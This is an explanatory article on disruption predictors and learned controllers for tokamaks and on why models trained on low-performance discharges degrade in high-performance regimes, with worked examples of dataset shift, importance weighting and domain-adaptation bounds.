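# Learned Controllers Trained in Low-Performance Regimes and Used in High-Performance Ones

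## Operating regimes and where the training data come from

A learned controller is a model, fitted to recorded data or trained in simulation, that chooses a machine's control actions. A learned predictor only warns of a coming failure, though its warning may trigger protective action. Both are most reliable in conditions that resemble their training data, but a demanding machine rarely stays in one set of conditions. Engineers divide these conditions into operating regimes, ranges within which the machine behaves in broadly the same way.

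Learned controllers get most of their training data from low-performance regimes, where operators run the machine gently and failures do little damage. They are then used in high-performance regimes, where protection matters most because one failure can wreck hardware that took years to build. That risk also makes it too expensive to collect examples of failure in those regimes.

Fusion research describes this dilemma most explicitly. Its leading machine, the tokamak, is a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Tokamak operators fear disruptions, which are sudden losses of that confinement. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, call the dilemma an "irreconcilable paradox" for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France. Deep-learning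 models that predict disruptions need many labelled examples, but ITER will have none when it starts and must strictly avoid producing any afterwards.

### Tokamaks, discharges and disruptions

Light nuclei such as deuterium and tritium fuse and release energy at temperatures above 100 million kelvin. No solid wall survives contact with matter that hot, so a tokamak uses a magnetic field to confine the plasma (a gas whose atoms have split into ions and electrons). Coils around the ring-shaped chamber supply one part of the field, and a current flowing through the plasma supplies another. This makes the design fragile, because a plasma that loses its current also loses part of the field confining it.

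Most tokamaks run in pulses, each called a discharge or shot. On J-TEXT, a medium-sized Chinese tokamak, a typical discharge carries about 200 kiloamperes and lasts 700 to 800 milliseconds. EAST, a larger Chinese machine, runs at about 450 kiloamperes for about 10 seconds. The largest machines carry millions of amperes.

A disruption ends a discharge in two stages, according to the review *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas* (Vega, Murari and colleagues, 2022). In the thermal quench, the plasma loses most of its internal energy within about a millisecond. The current quench follows immediately, and the plasma current decays over a few milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. *Identification and Characterization of a New Disruption Regime in ADITYA-U Tokamak* (2025) explains that, because of the plasma's inductance, the falling current induces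 a surge of voltage around the plasma ring, which briefly sustains the current before it decays.

That voltage can also do harm. Collisions slow a fast electron less than a slow one, so in a strong enough electric field some electrons keep accelerating and form a beam of runaway electrons moving at close to the speed of light. *AI-accelerated fusion* (Rea, 2026), a lecture by an MIT disruption researcher, shows such a beam striking the inner wall of Alcator C-Mod, an American tokamak, and the melted metal that runaway electrons left inside JET, a large European one.

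The damage grows with performance. The thermal quench deposits the plasma's stored heat on the wall, so more stored energy means a heavier heat load. The energy in the magnetic field of the plasma current rises with the square of that current, so tripling the current means nine times as much energy is released in the current quench. Forces on the structure come from currents crossing magnetic fields, and they grow with both. Larger plasmas also put more heat on each part of the wall, because volume grows faster than wall area. For ITER, Vega and colleagues say the forces could exceed the weight of an Airbus A380, and the heat loads could be more than ten times what the most resistant materials can take before melting.

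### Raising an alarm and steering the plasma

Rea's lecture describes three ways an operator can deal with disruptions. The first is to accept the damage, as operators of small experimental machines often do. The second is to mitigate it, for instance by injecting a large quantity of gas or a shattered frozen pellet, so that the plasma radiates its energy over the whole wall instead of scorching one part. The third is to avoid the disruption by detecting its precursors and steering the plasma away from the unstable region.

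A learned predictor fits most naturally into mitigation. On DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) turns the current measurements into a score for the risk of disruption. Each evaluation takes less than 200 microseconds, and when the score crosses a preset threshold, the control system starts a fast shutdown. Such a model has no effect on the plasma until it triggers the alarm, which ends the discharge. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications to Disruptions* (Rea, Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) lists a deep-learning predictor of this kind as a candidate trigger for the mitigation systems of ITER and SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts.

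A learned feedback controller, by contrast, acts throughout the discharge. It repeatedly reads the state of the plasma and changes the heating, fuelling or coil currents, so it helps produce the conditions it will face next.

Some systems fall between the two. In March 2026 a team at DIII-D connected the learned random-forest predictor to a hand-designed feedback controller, which adjusted heating beams and gas valves in response to the measurements that were raising the risk score. The team had first retrained the predictor on data from the high-pressure scenario where it would be used. At TCV, a Swiss tokamak, researchers used reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, to design the ramp-down of a discharge inside a simulator fitted to about 400 shots. The resulting policy is learned, but it takes only the time as input, so it amounts to a plan drawn up in advance,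 with no feedback from the plasma.

The best-known evidence on the move from low to high performance concerns disruption predictors. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario adaptive disruption prediction study for next generation burning-plasma tokamaks*, found that predictors trained on plentiful low-performance discharges worked poorly in the high-performance regime of the same machine. A controller trained at low performance might do better or worse, because a missed alarm is a different kind of error from a bad control decision.

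### Low and high performance in numbers

Researchers set the boundary between low- and high-performance regimes separately for each machine, usually by plasma current, magnetic field, heating power and plasma pressure. For example, in *Augmenting the extrapolation of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues sorted the 3,819 validated discharges from the Chinese tokamak HL-3 into four bands for each of five quantities. The table gives the least and most demanding bands for each quantity.

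| Quantity | Gentlest band | Discharges | Most demanding band | Discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | up to 520 kA | 2,570 | 1,000–1,700 kA | 220 |
| Magnetic field | up to 1.55 T | 2,652 | 1.78–2.2 T | 141 |
| Edge safety factor | 4.5–10 | 2,495 | 1.8–3.7 | 159 |
| Stored energy | up to 160 kJ | 2,545 | 300–700 kJ | 148 |
| Normalised beta | up to 1.5 | 2,485 | 2.5–5 | 207 |

The edge safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line near the plasma's edge travels the long way round the ring for each turn the short way. Raising the current lowers it, and low values bring the plasma closer to instability. Normalised beta is the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, scaled by the current, the field and the plasma's width. The table has no row for heating power, but heating affects the last two rows because it raises both the stored energy and the pressure.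 In one HL-3 discharge, normalised beta climbed towards 4 as the heating beams came on, and magnetic instabilities grew at the same time. Confinement then degraded, and the predictor triggered a gas injection.

For every quantity in the table, about two-thirds of the discharges lie in the least demanding band and only about 4 to 6% in the most demanding one. These are shares of all discharges, only some of which ended in disruption.

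A machine can also be high-performance by one measure and low-performance by another. J-TEXT's typical field of about 2 tesla would fall in HL-3's top band, but its typical current would fall in the bottom one. What counts as "high" also varies widely between machines. ITER's maximum current of 15 million amperes, for example, is almost nine times the upper limit of HL-3's top band.

Large archives can still yield few examples of failure. Rea's lecture describes a software library that gives access to about 75,000 discharges from DIII-D and 40,000 from EAST. The training set for one DIII-D alarm, which detects plasmas that become too dense in a high-pressure state called H-mode, contained about 4,000 stable discharges and about 90 failures. Sampled at individual moments, these discharges provided 1.5 million stable samples and 768 samples from the run-up to a failure.

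Failures can be common at high performance. Vega and colleagues report that in JET tests with a metal wall like the one planned for ITER, up to 80% of discharges ended in disruptions in the baseline scenario, the standard recipe for ITER operation. In the hybrid scenario, an alternative recipe, about 20% did. A larger machine may not be able to tolerate such failures.

### Counting hits and false alarms

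Suppose a predictor gives each of ten discharges a risk score between 0 and 1. The four that go on to disrupt score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six safe discharges score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds for three of the four disruptions, a true positive rate of 75%. It also sounds for one of the six safe discharges, a false positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth disruption but raises the number of false alarms from one to two.

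Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case. Four disruptions and six safe discharges make 24 pairs, and the disruption scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

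An alarm can have a good AUC and still be useless. If a new regime halved every score in the example, the ranking would not change, so the AUC would stay at 0.875. But the highest score would fall to 0.45, and if the threshold stayed at 0.5, the alarm would never sound.

According to *First Real-Time Application of Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting* (Sabbagh, 2023), ITER needs roughly 50 milliseconds of warning before the current quench, so a correct alarm that comes later than that is in practice a miss.

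APODIS, one of JET's real-time predictors, recognised more than 98% of disruptions, with an average warning of hundreds of milliseconds, and raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of safe cases. Suppose a predictor with these rates ran on a machine where only one discharge in a hundred was heading for a disruption. In 1,000 discharges, it would catch nearly all of the 10 disruptions but also stop about 20 of the 990 healthy discharges, so two alarms in three would be false. Each false alarm ends an experiment and, as Vega and colleagues point out, carries some risk of damage itself. This calculation optimistically assumes that the rates measured on JET would hold on a new machine.

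### The tolerable rate and the machines about to test it

Rea puts the acceptable disruption rate for next-generation machines at under 1%, and Liu and colleagues give the same limit for ITER at full power. Vega and colleagues cite an older, looser requirement of fewer than 5% of pulses at ITER's maximum current. JET's disruption rates of 80% and 20% far exceed both limits. Using a predictor to trigger mitigation cannot by itself lower the rate, because mitigation makes a disruption less severe but doesn't prevent it. Lowering the rate requires operators to plan safer discharges or a controller to steer the plasma away from disruptions. This is one reason learned controllers attract interest, even though the evidence on predictors is more developed.

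ITER won't need either for some years. 罗 (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, reported for Xinhua that crews installed the seventh of the machine's nine main modules on 25 and 26 November 2026. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, after which welders will close the ring. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility* gives the project's goals as research operation in 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036 and deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. The eventual aim, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is to produce 500 megawatts for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating.

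The chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building SPARC, called the machine "about 80% complete" in August 2026 (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Later that month the company said SPARC would start "in coming months" with a simple first plasma, followed by gradually more powerful pulses until fusion yields more energy than the plasma needs to sustain it (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company has not decided how to reach that point. It could run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in a calmer state called L-mode, or use a weaker field with the plasma in H-mode, where the edge is hotter and the pressure higher. A predictor trained on SPARC's early pulses could therefore face either of two quite different high-performance regimes.

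Both machines will therefore record their gentlest discharges first and need protection most during later ones. Why would a model that works on the early discharges fail on the later ones? Which changes to its training data, inputs or alarm threshold would repair it, and how much high-performance data would each repair need? Cars near the limit of tyre grip and drones in strong wind pose a similar problem, although their failures cost less and feedback comes faster. Would a repair that works in a tokamak also work elsewhere?

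## What changes between regimes and how it misleads a learned model

A predictor fits a relation between measurements and outcomes. Write x for the measurements at one moment, such as the plasma's current, density and magnetic fluctuations, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if a failure follows and 0 if it does not. An operating regime then has a joint probability distribution with two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

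*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. The joint distribution is the product of p(x), how often the machine visits each state, and p(y|x), the chance of failure in that state, which the predictor tries to learn. Higher performance can change either factor or both, and the right repair depends on which ones change.

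### Four kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates), p(x), changes, but p(y|x) stays the same. The machine spends more time in states that used to be rare, but each state is as dangerous as before. A predictor can still become less accurate because it had few training examples of those states or because they are harder to judge.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same measurements carry a different risk. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank this as the hardest shift that researchers had tackled. They set aside simultaneous changes in both factors as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. A tokamak that moves to high performance may well change both. In that case, only labelled data from the new regime or reliable physics can show how the measurements now relate to risk.

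The frequency of failure can also change while failures and safe cases each look the same as before. This shift is the easiest to correct, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard method, which applies Bayes' theorem to the model's output. Suppose half the cases in a predictor's training data were failures, and it outputs a risk of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one case in a hundred fails in use, the prior odds of failure are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are then 4 to 99, a risk of about 4%.

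Developers often create this shift themselves. For example, Liu and colleagues trained their disruption predictor on three safe samples for every disruptive one, because safe samples would otherwise dominate the training data. Correcting for this requires the true failure rate, which nobody knows for a regime the machine has not yet entered.

The new regime may also contain inputs that never occurred in training. The model still returns a score for them, but the score depends on how the model happens to extrapolate, and it can't be checked against the training data.

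*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example. The training inputs sit on the odd marks of a finely marked ruler and are all safe, while the target inputs sit on the even marks and are all failures. No input occurs in both sets, so the example is consistent with covariate shift, the assumption that p(y|x) is the same everywhere. The two sets also cover the ruler almost identically. Yet a model that learned "safe" from the training set is wrong on nearly every target input. Assuming covariate shift is therefore not enough to guarantee that a model will work on the target inputs.

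The direction of causation further complicates the choice of assumption. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and changed frequency for problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A disruption predictor has both kinds of input. Excessive density helps cause a disruption, while a growing magnetic fluctuation is a symptom of an instability already under way.

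### Reweighting the training data

The classic remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. It multiplies each training example's contribution to the error by the ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that states common in the target regime count for more. Suppose 90% of the training samples come from moderate heating and 10% from strong heating, and a model errs on 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its error in training is 3.8%. In the target regime the proportions are 30% and 70%, so the error there is 14.6%. The weights are 1/3 for moderate heating and 7 for strong heating, and the weighted training error is 0.9 × 1/3 × 2% + 0.1 × 7 × 20%, which is also 14.6%. A developer who minimises the weighted error is therefore minimising the target error, without a single labelled example from the target.

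Weighting the training samples increases variance. One common measure of effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the 1,000 training samples in this example have an effective sample size of only 200, because most of the total weight is on 100 of them.

The loss grows quickly as the regimes move apart. Suppose an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both regimes, but its mean is 0 in the source and 3 in the target. The weight is then exp(3x − 4.5), which has no upper limit, and about 8,100 source samples equal one from the target.

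Several methods reduce large weights. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the density ratio between the target and a mixture of source and target, which keeps the ratio below a fixed limit. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses applying an adjustable exponent that moves the weights towards 1, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

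Sometimes it is better not to reweight the source data. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), a model fitted to unweighted source data could outperform the weighted versions, even when the weights used the true density ratio. Under covariate shift, the correct output for each input stays the same, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn it from unweighted data.

None of this helps where the source has no data. A predictor trained only on HL-3 discharges that peak below 520 kiloamperes has no training examples at 1,000 kiloamperes, so the denominator of the weight is zero there and no example exists to be weighted.

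The weighted error then leaves out the model's errors in conditions absent from training. In a variant of the heating example, the target has 30% moderate heating, 50% strong heating and 20% very strong heating. Very strong heating is absent from training, and the model errs on it half the time. The true target error is 20.6%, but the weighted training error is 10.6%. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that importance weighting understates the risk of every model when the target extends beyond the training data.

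Fang and colleagues also showed that labelled target points can fill the gap. They trained classifiers to separate red from blue points in a grid of four squares, using training data from only the left two squares and one labelled target point from each of the four. In one arrangement of the colours, the boundary learned on the left happened to work on the right too, but in another, ordinary weighting failed completely. Their method, which weights the training data where it covers the target and adds the labelled target points where it does not, succeeded in both. For a tokamak, the equivalent points would include disruptions at high performance.

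### One warning signal and three changes

Different regime changes can cause different errors in the same alarm, even when it uses only one warning signal. Suppose that in training, safe cases and failures are equally common, and the signal follows N(0, 1) in safe cases and N(3, 1) before a failure. An alarm that sounds above 1.5 gives false alarms in 6.7% of safe cases and misses 6.7% of failures. The table shows how this alarm performs after three different regime changes. The last column gives the true probability of failure when the signal is 3.

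| Regime | Safe mean | Pre-failure mean | False alarms | Missed failures | AUC | Risk at a reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 | 99% |
| (a) Both means rise by 2 | 2 | 5 | 69% | 0.02% | 0.98 | 18% |
| (b) The means converge | 1 | 2 | 31% | 31% | 0.76 | 82% |
| (c) The classes swap | 3 | 0 | 93% | 93% | 0.02 | 1% |

In case (a), the alarm catches almost every failure but also stops 69% of the safe discharges. Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5 restores both error rates to 6.7%. This is strictly concept shift, since a reading of 3 no longer implies the same probability of failure. But subtracting 2 from every reading removes the shift, and an engineer who knows that the readings have only moved by a constant can find the right correction from unlabelled readings.

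In case (b), the signal has lost information. Raising the threshold to 2.5 brings false alarms back to 6.7%, but the alarm then misses 69% of failures. At a threshold of 1.5 the two error rates are equal, and no other threshold gives a lower average. Only other signals can fix this, and matching the original alarm would take nine independent signals of this quality.

In case (c), the readings carry as much information as before, but their meaning is reversed. An alarm that sounded *below* 1.5 would be as accurate as the original was in training. Half the readings still cluster around 0 and half around 3, as in training, so a monitor that checks only the inputs detects no change even though the alarm gets 93% of cases wrong.

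When the classes are unequal in size, the swap visibly changes the distribution of readings, but the cause remains ambiguous. Suppose 5% of cases are failures. After the swap, 95% of readings cluster around 3 and 5% around 0. The readings would look the same if the signal had kept its meaning and failures had risen from 5% to 95%. More generally, joint distributions that produce the same inputs can't be told apart without labels or an assumption about how the distributions may differ (Tasche, 2023).

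A few labels would probably be enough to show whether the swap had happened. If three failures occurred in case (c), the old alarm would have an 81% chance of missing all three, compared with 0.03% if nothing had changed. Safe discharges would also reveal the swap, because most of them would set off the alarm, and they do far less harm than failures.

But when an alarm triggers protective action, this evidence is lost, because nobody learns whether the discharge would have survived without it. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting the Extrapolation Capability of Disruption Prediction to Extended Parameter Regimes*, faced this problem on HL-3, where the mitigation system had ended many of the archived discharges. They could not tell which of these plasmas were already heading for a disruption, so they discarded the last 200 milliseconds of each discharge and labelled the rest of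 it as safe.

### Physical causes of each case

Sensors are the most common source of case (a). Liu and colleagues, who moved a predictor from EAST to J-TEXT, list differences in hardware, position and noise among the reasons input signals change between machines. Within one machine, a larger plasma current produces a stronger magnetic field, so a disturbance of the same relative size gives a larger reading on a magnetic sensor. Rescaling the readings corrects this. But if the reading exceeds the sensor's range, safe and dangerous plasmas both give the maximum value and rescaling cannot distinguish them, which is case (b).

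Actuators can saturate too. At low plasma current, the control coils may have enough spare power to push a drifting plasma back into place. At high plasma current, they may already be near their limit, so the same drift leads to a failure. A predictor that receives only the plasma's position then faces concept shift. If it also receives the coil currents, it may instead face combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. Saturation affects a learned controller more directly, because a larger command no longer produces a larger effect.

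A change of wall material can also make a signal less informative. J-TEXT has a carbon wall, so light from carbon ions is a useful guide to the impurities in its plasma. EAST has a metal wall, and Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, judged that this light alone could not show the state of its impurities. They added the voltage around the plasma ring as a further input. The remedy for case (b) is to add information in this way rather than change a threshold.

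New instabilities change the mix of disruption causes. *Implementing deep learning-based disruption predictor in a shifting data environment* (Yang, Zhong and Zhang, 2024) reports that both the causes of disruption and the diagnostic data shifted when HL-3 moved from low to high parameters. Suppose a predictor catches 95% of disruptions with one cause and 40% of those with another. If the first cause accounts for 90% of disruptions at low performance, the predictor catches 89.5% overall. If it accounts for only 30% at high performance, the predictor catches 56.5%, even though its detection rate for each cause hasn't changed. An instability that leaves no trace in the predictor's inputs is worse still, because plasmas about to disrupt then look safe.

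The later HL-3 study gives some evidence that different physical changes degrade a predictor in different ways. A standard deep-learning predictor mainly learned correlations between the values of plasma parameters and the risk of disruption, and Yang and colleagues found that such correlations often hold in only one regime. Accuracy declined steadily as they tested at higher current, higher field or lower safety factor. As stored energy and normalised beta rose, accuracy changed little at first and then dropped sharply. They suggest that the plasma may have changed its mode of confinement at that point, but they did not test this. They measured accuracy by AUC, which does not depend on the alarm threshold, so changing the threshold could not have recovered the lost accuracy.

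Existing machines offer the least preparation for self-heating. When deuterium and tritium fuse, about a fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which the magnetic field can hold inside the plasma. At ITER's goal of 500 megawatts, alpha particles would supply about 100 megawatts, twice the external heating. Operators set most of the heating in today's experiments, but in a self-heated plasma it would depend mainly on the plasma's own temperature and density, so the same external power could accompany very different conditions. Liu and colleagues count alpha heating among the causes of disruption that past data do not represent. It is an open question whether alpha heating would mostly shift, blur or reverse familiar signals.

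A complete reversal like case (c) is rare, but partial ones occur. At high enough speed, the air pushing on an aircraft's deflected aileron twists the wing so far that the aircraft rolls opposite to the command. A controller trained at lower speeds would then make every roll error worse. Work on the Chinese tokamak HL-2A found contradictory patterns between low and high performance. A learned controller can also shift its own inputs.

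### A bound on the error in the new regime

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on how badly a model can do after any of these changes. For every model h in a chosen family, such as all alarms with a single threshold:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of cases the model gets wrong in its training regime. The distance d measures how differently the two regimes distribute their inputs, counting only differences that change how often models in this family disagree with each other. For any two models in the family, the rate of disagreement may differ between regimes, and ½d is the largest such difference. Two threshold alarms disagree exactly when a reading falls between their thresholds, so here ½d is the largest difference between regimes in the share of readings that any one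 interval contains. In practice, researchers estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better the classifier does, the larger the distance.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family suits both regimes, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a model that works on the target.

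To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. The error of h on the target is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the sum of the two models' errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Estimating d from finite samples adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

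The next table applies the bound for threshold alarms that sound on high readings to the alarm with a threshold of 1.5. Each error is the average of the false-alarm and missed-failure rates, because the two classes are equally common.

| Case | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both means rise by 2 | 6.7% | 35.5% | 31.5% | 74% | 35% |
| (b) The means converge | 6.7% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 78% | 31% |
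| (c) The classes swap | 6.7% | 0% | 100% | 107% | 93% |

In case (c) the distance is zero because the inputs have not changed, so the whole problem is in λ. Any model gets each input right in one regime and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this, however much there is, because λ depends on the target's labels.

The bound is far too loose to certify a safety system, since it allows an error of 74% where the true figure is 35%. It is useful for separating the sources of error that a repair can reduce from those it can't. Subtracting 2 from the readings in case (a) reduces the distance to zero and λ to 13.4%, so the bound falls to 20%. Methods that align the inputs of two regimes aim for this effect. But *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where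 a model with matched features and a small source error still fails on the target. The ruler example has the same structure, with a tiny distance and a λ close to 100%.

Adding the regime as an input to the model does not solve the problem either. One model could then raise the alarm on high readings in the old regime and on low readings in the new one, which would lower λ in case (c) to 13.4%. But the added input also separates the two regimes perfectly, so ½d can rise to 100%. Without labels from the new regime, the model cannot learn which rule to apply there.

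### Finding out which shift has occurred

With some labelled target data, engineers can measure the contributions of the different shifts directly. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the regimes on the inputs they share. They first train a classifier to tell source from target, then give most weight to the inputs it cannot confidently assign to either. The total loss of accuracy splits into three parts:

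- the change in error from the source's usual inputs to the shared ones, with the old relation between input and outcome
- the change in error on the shared inputs when the new relation replaces the old one
- the change in error from the shared inputs to the target's usual ones, with the new relation

The repair depends on which part is large. If the first is large, the target contains more of the cases that were already hard, and reweighting the source data may help. If the second is large, that is a sign of concept shift, and engineers need new labels or new inputs. If the third is large, the model does badly on rare or unseen inputs, and engineers need to collect examples of them. In one test, a model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method is meant for such cases, where there are enough labels from the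 new place to evaluate a model but too few to train one.

High-performance tokamak discharges may only partly meet that condition. Safe discharges can supply many labels, but the missed-alarm rate depends on the few that disrupt. The inputs shared by both regimes may also be the ones that matter least. A discharge that reaches 1,500 kiloamperes passes through low currents first, so its early data overlap with the low-performance archive, but its data at full current, when a disruption would do the most damage, do not.

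## Tokamak predictors trained at low performance and tested at high

To isolate the effect of the regime, researchers can train a predictor on a tokamak's low-performance discharges and test it on the same tokamak's high-performance ones. The wall and sensors are largely the same in both, so most of any loss of accuracy comes from the change of regime. Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment in 2021 with data from several existing tokamaks. They used the predictor from the group's earlier paper, *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (Zhu, Rea and colleagues, 2020), which examined what a predictor can learn about one tokamak from another's data.

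### The hybrid predictor

The group developed the predictor on DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod, which differ widely. C-Mod was small, with a metal wall, a magnetic field of up to 8 tesla and a plasma pressure of up to about 2 atmospheres. The middle of its plasma was 0.68 metres from the centre of the ring, compared with 1.67 metres on DIII-D and 1.85 on EAST. DIII-D has a carbon wall, and EAST's wall combines carbon, molybdenum and tungsten.

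The predictor uses 12 signals available on all three machines. Many are ratios, which are easier to compare between machines than raw readings. They include the plasma's density as a fraction of the Greenwald limit (an empirical ceiling on density), the radiated power as a fraction of the input power, and the edge safety factor. Another is poloidal beta, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the pressure of the magnetic field that its own current produces. A few signals, such as the voltage around the ring, keep their ordinary units.

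Each input to the network is a sequence of ten consecutive readings of the 12 signals, or 120 numbers. The network processes it in three stages:

1. Two convolutional layers pick out short-term trends. Each has six sets of filters, which cover the latest reading alone, the latest two, and so on up to six, so they can detect how fast a signal is rising and whether the rise is speeding up.
2. Two recurrent layers, which keep a memory of earlier readings, link changes in different signals across the whole sequence.
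3. Another convolutional layer and a fully connected layer compress the result to 12 numbers, which the final layer turns into a risk score between 0 and 1.

The group averaged the scores of 12 such networks, each trained from a different random starting point. They tested the predictor on each recorded discharge one reading at a time, and it raised an alarm if the average score passed a threshold. They evaluated accuracy at 50 milliseconds before the disruption, to leave time for mitigation. The table shows the training data and results for each machine.

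| Machine | Training discharges | Of which disruptive | Time between readings | Final phase labelled unstable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 3,343 | 692 | 5 ms | 75 ms | 0.801 |
| DIII-D | 5,286 | 732 | 10 ms | 400 ms | 0.947 |
| EAST | 8,296 | 2,301 | 25 ms | 500 ms | 0.973 |

C-Mod's low score has a physical explanation. The group compared disruptive and safe data from C-Mod using t-SNE, which places similar data points close together on a flat map. Single readings formed no clear clusters. With ten-reading sequences, about 60% of the disruptive data separated into three clusters, but the other 40% stayed mixed with the safe data. Most of these mixed disruptive sequences came from plasmas that molybdenum impurities had cooled by radiation within a few tens of milliseconds. The 12 signals gave too little warning of this, so the group expected any predictor that used them to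 miss many such disruptions.

### Which data carry over between machines

In the 2020 experiments, Zhu and colleagues treated each machine in turn as a new device and the other two as existing ones. When EAST was the new device, one training set contained 20 disruptive EAST discharges, thousands of safe EAST discharges, and more than a thousand discharges from DIII-D and C-Mod. The predictor trained on this set had an AUC of 0.959, close to the 0.973 reached with all 2,301 disruptive EAST discharges. It wrongly ranked 4.1% of pairs of disruptive and safe discharges, compared with 2.7% when all the EAST disruptions were included.

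Disruptive discharges borrowed from other machines improved accuracy whichever machine was the target, but borrowed safe discharges seemed to reduce it. Safe discharges already far outnumbered disruptive ones, which might have explained the reduction. The group tested this by using only a quarter of C-Mod's safe discharges, or 15% of DIII-D's, to make the two classes roughly equal in size. They concluded that the imbalance was not the cause.

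Their explanation is that data from safe discharges mostly reflect how each machine operates and what its sensors record, whereas plasmas close to disruption behave alike on different machines. Shortly before a disruption, for example, the voltage around the ring tends to rise, the current becomes more concentrated in the plasma's core, and magnetic disturbances that have stopped rotating tend to grow.

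Bayes' theorem shows why a predictor needs both kinds of data:

odds of failure given x = prior odds × p(x | failure) / p(x | safe)

Suppose a certain voltage reading appears before 20% of disruptions on both an old machine and a new one. It also appears in 1% of safe discharges on the old machine and 10% on the new one. If disruptions and safe discharges are equally common, the reading implies a 95% risk of disruption on the old machine but only 67% on the new one. A developer could learn the 20% figure from the old machine's disruptions, but would have to learn the 10% figure from the new machine's safe discharges.

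The group also softened the labels on data from other machines, because nobody knows how a discharge from one machine would have ended on another. When the target was C-Mod, they labeled disruptive sequences from the other machines 0.92 instead of 1. When the target was EAST, they labeled safe sequences from the other machines 0.09 instead of 0. They reported that this greatly improved accuracy across machines.

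The group found that data from existing machines alone were not enough for a new machine. The result with 20 disruptions also relied on thousands of safe discharges from the target machine. A tokamak entering a new high-performance regime has few discharges in that regime, whether disruptive or safe.

Later work by the group's lead author also suggests that failures are only partly alike across machines. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Data-driven study of major disruption prediction and plasma instabilities across multiple tokamaks*, Zhu fitted a boundary for the start of tearing modes, instabilities that break and reconnect magnetic field lines and often precede disruptions. The boundary classified 88% of DIII-D discharges correctly in offline analysis. It also showed some promise on C-Mod and EAST, but the relative importance of the plasma parameters differed between machines, which Zhu took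 as a sign that tearing modes may have different triggers on different machines.

### Changing the regime on one machine

The 2021 study divided discharges by performance as well as by machine. Predictors trained on a machine's low-performance discharges did poorly on its high-performance ones, even when the training data was plentiful. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to differences between the two regimes in the distributions of "tightly correlated signals" related to disruptions.

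A model can err on correlated signals even when each one stays within its usual range. Suppose two signals each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at low performance, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. Low-performance training data would then include many cases in which both signals are near 1.5. A reading of 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other is nearly two billion times less likely, so the data would contain no useful examples of it. Checking each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because both values are ordinary on their own.

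In a lecture, Maris, an MIT doctoral student, reproduced a plot by Zhu in which high- and low-performance discharges fall into separate groups. The plot uses principal component analysis, which reduces many signals to the few combinations that vary most. The separation shows that the inputs differ between regimes, but not whether the same input carries a different risk in each regime. Either difference, or both, could cause the poor accuracy at high performance.

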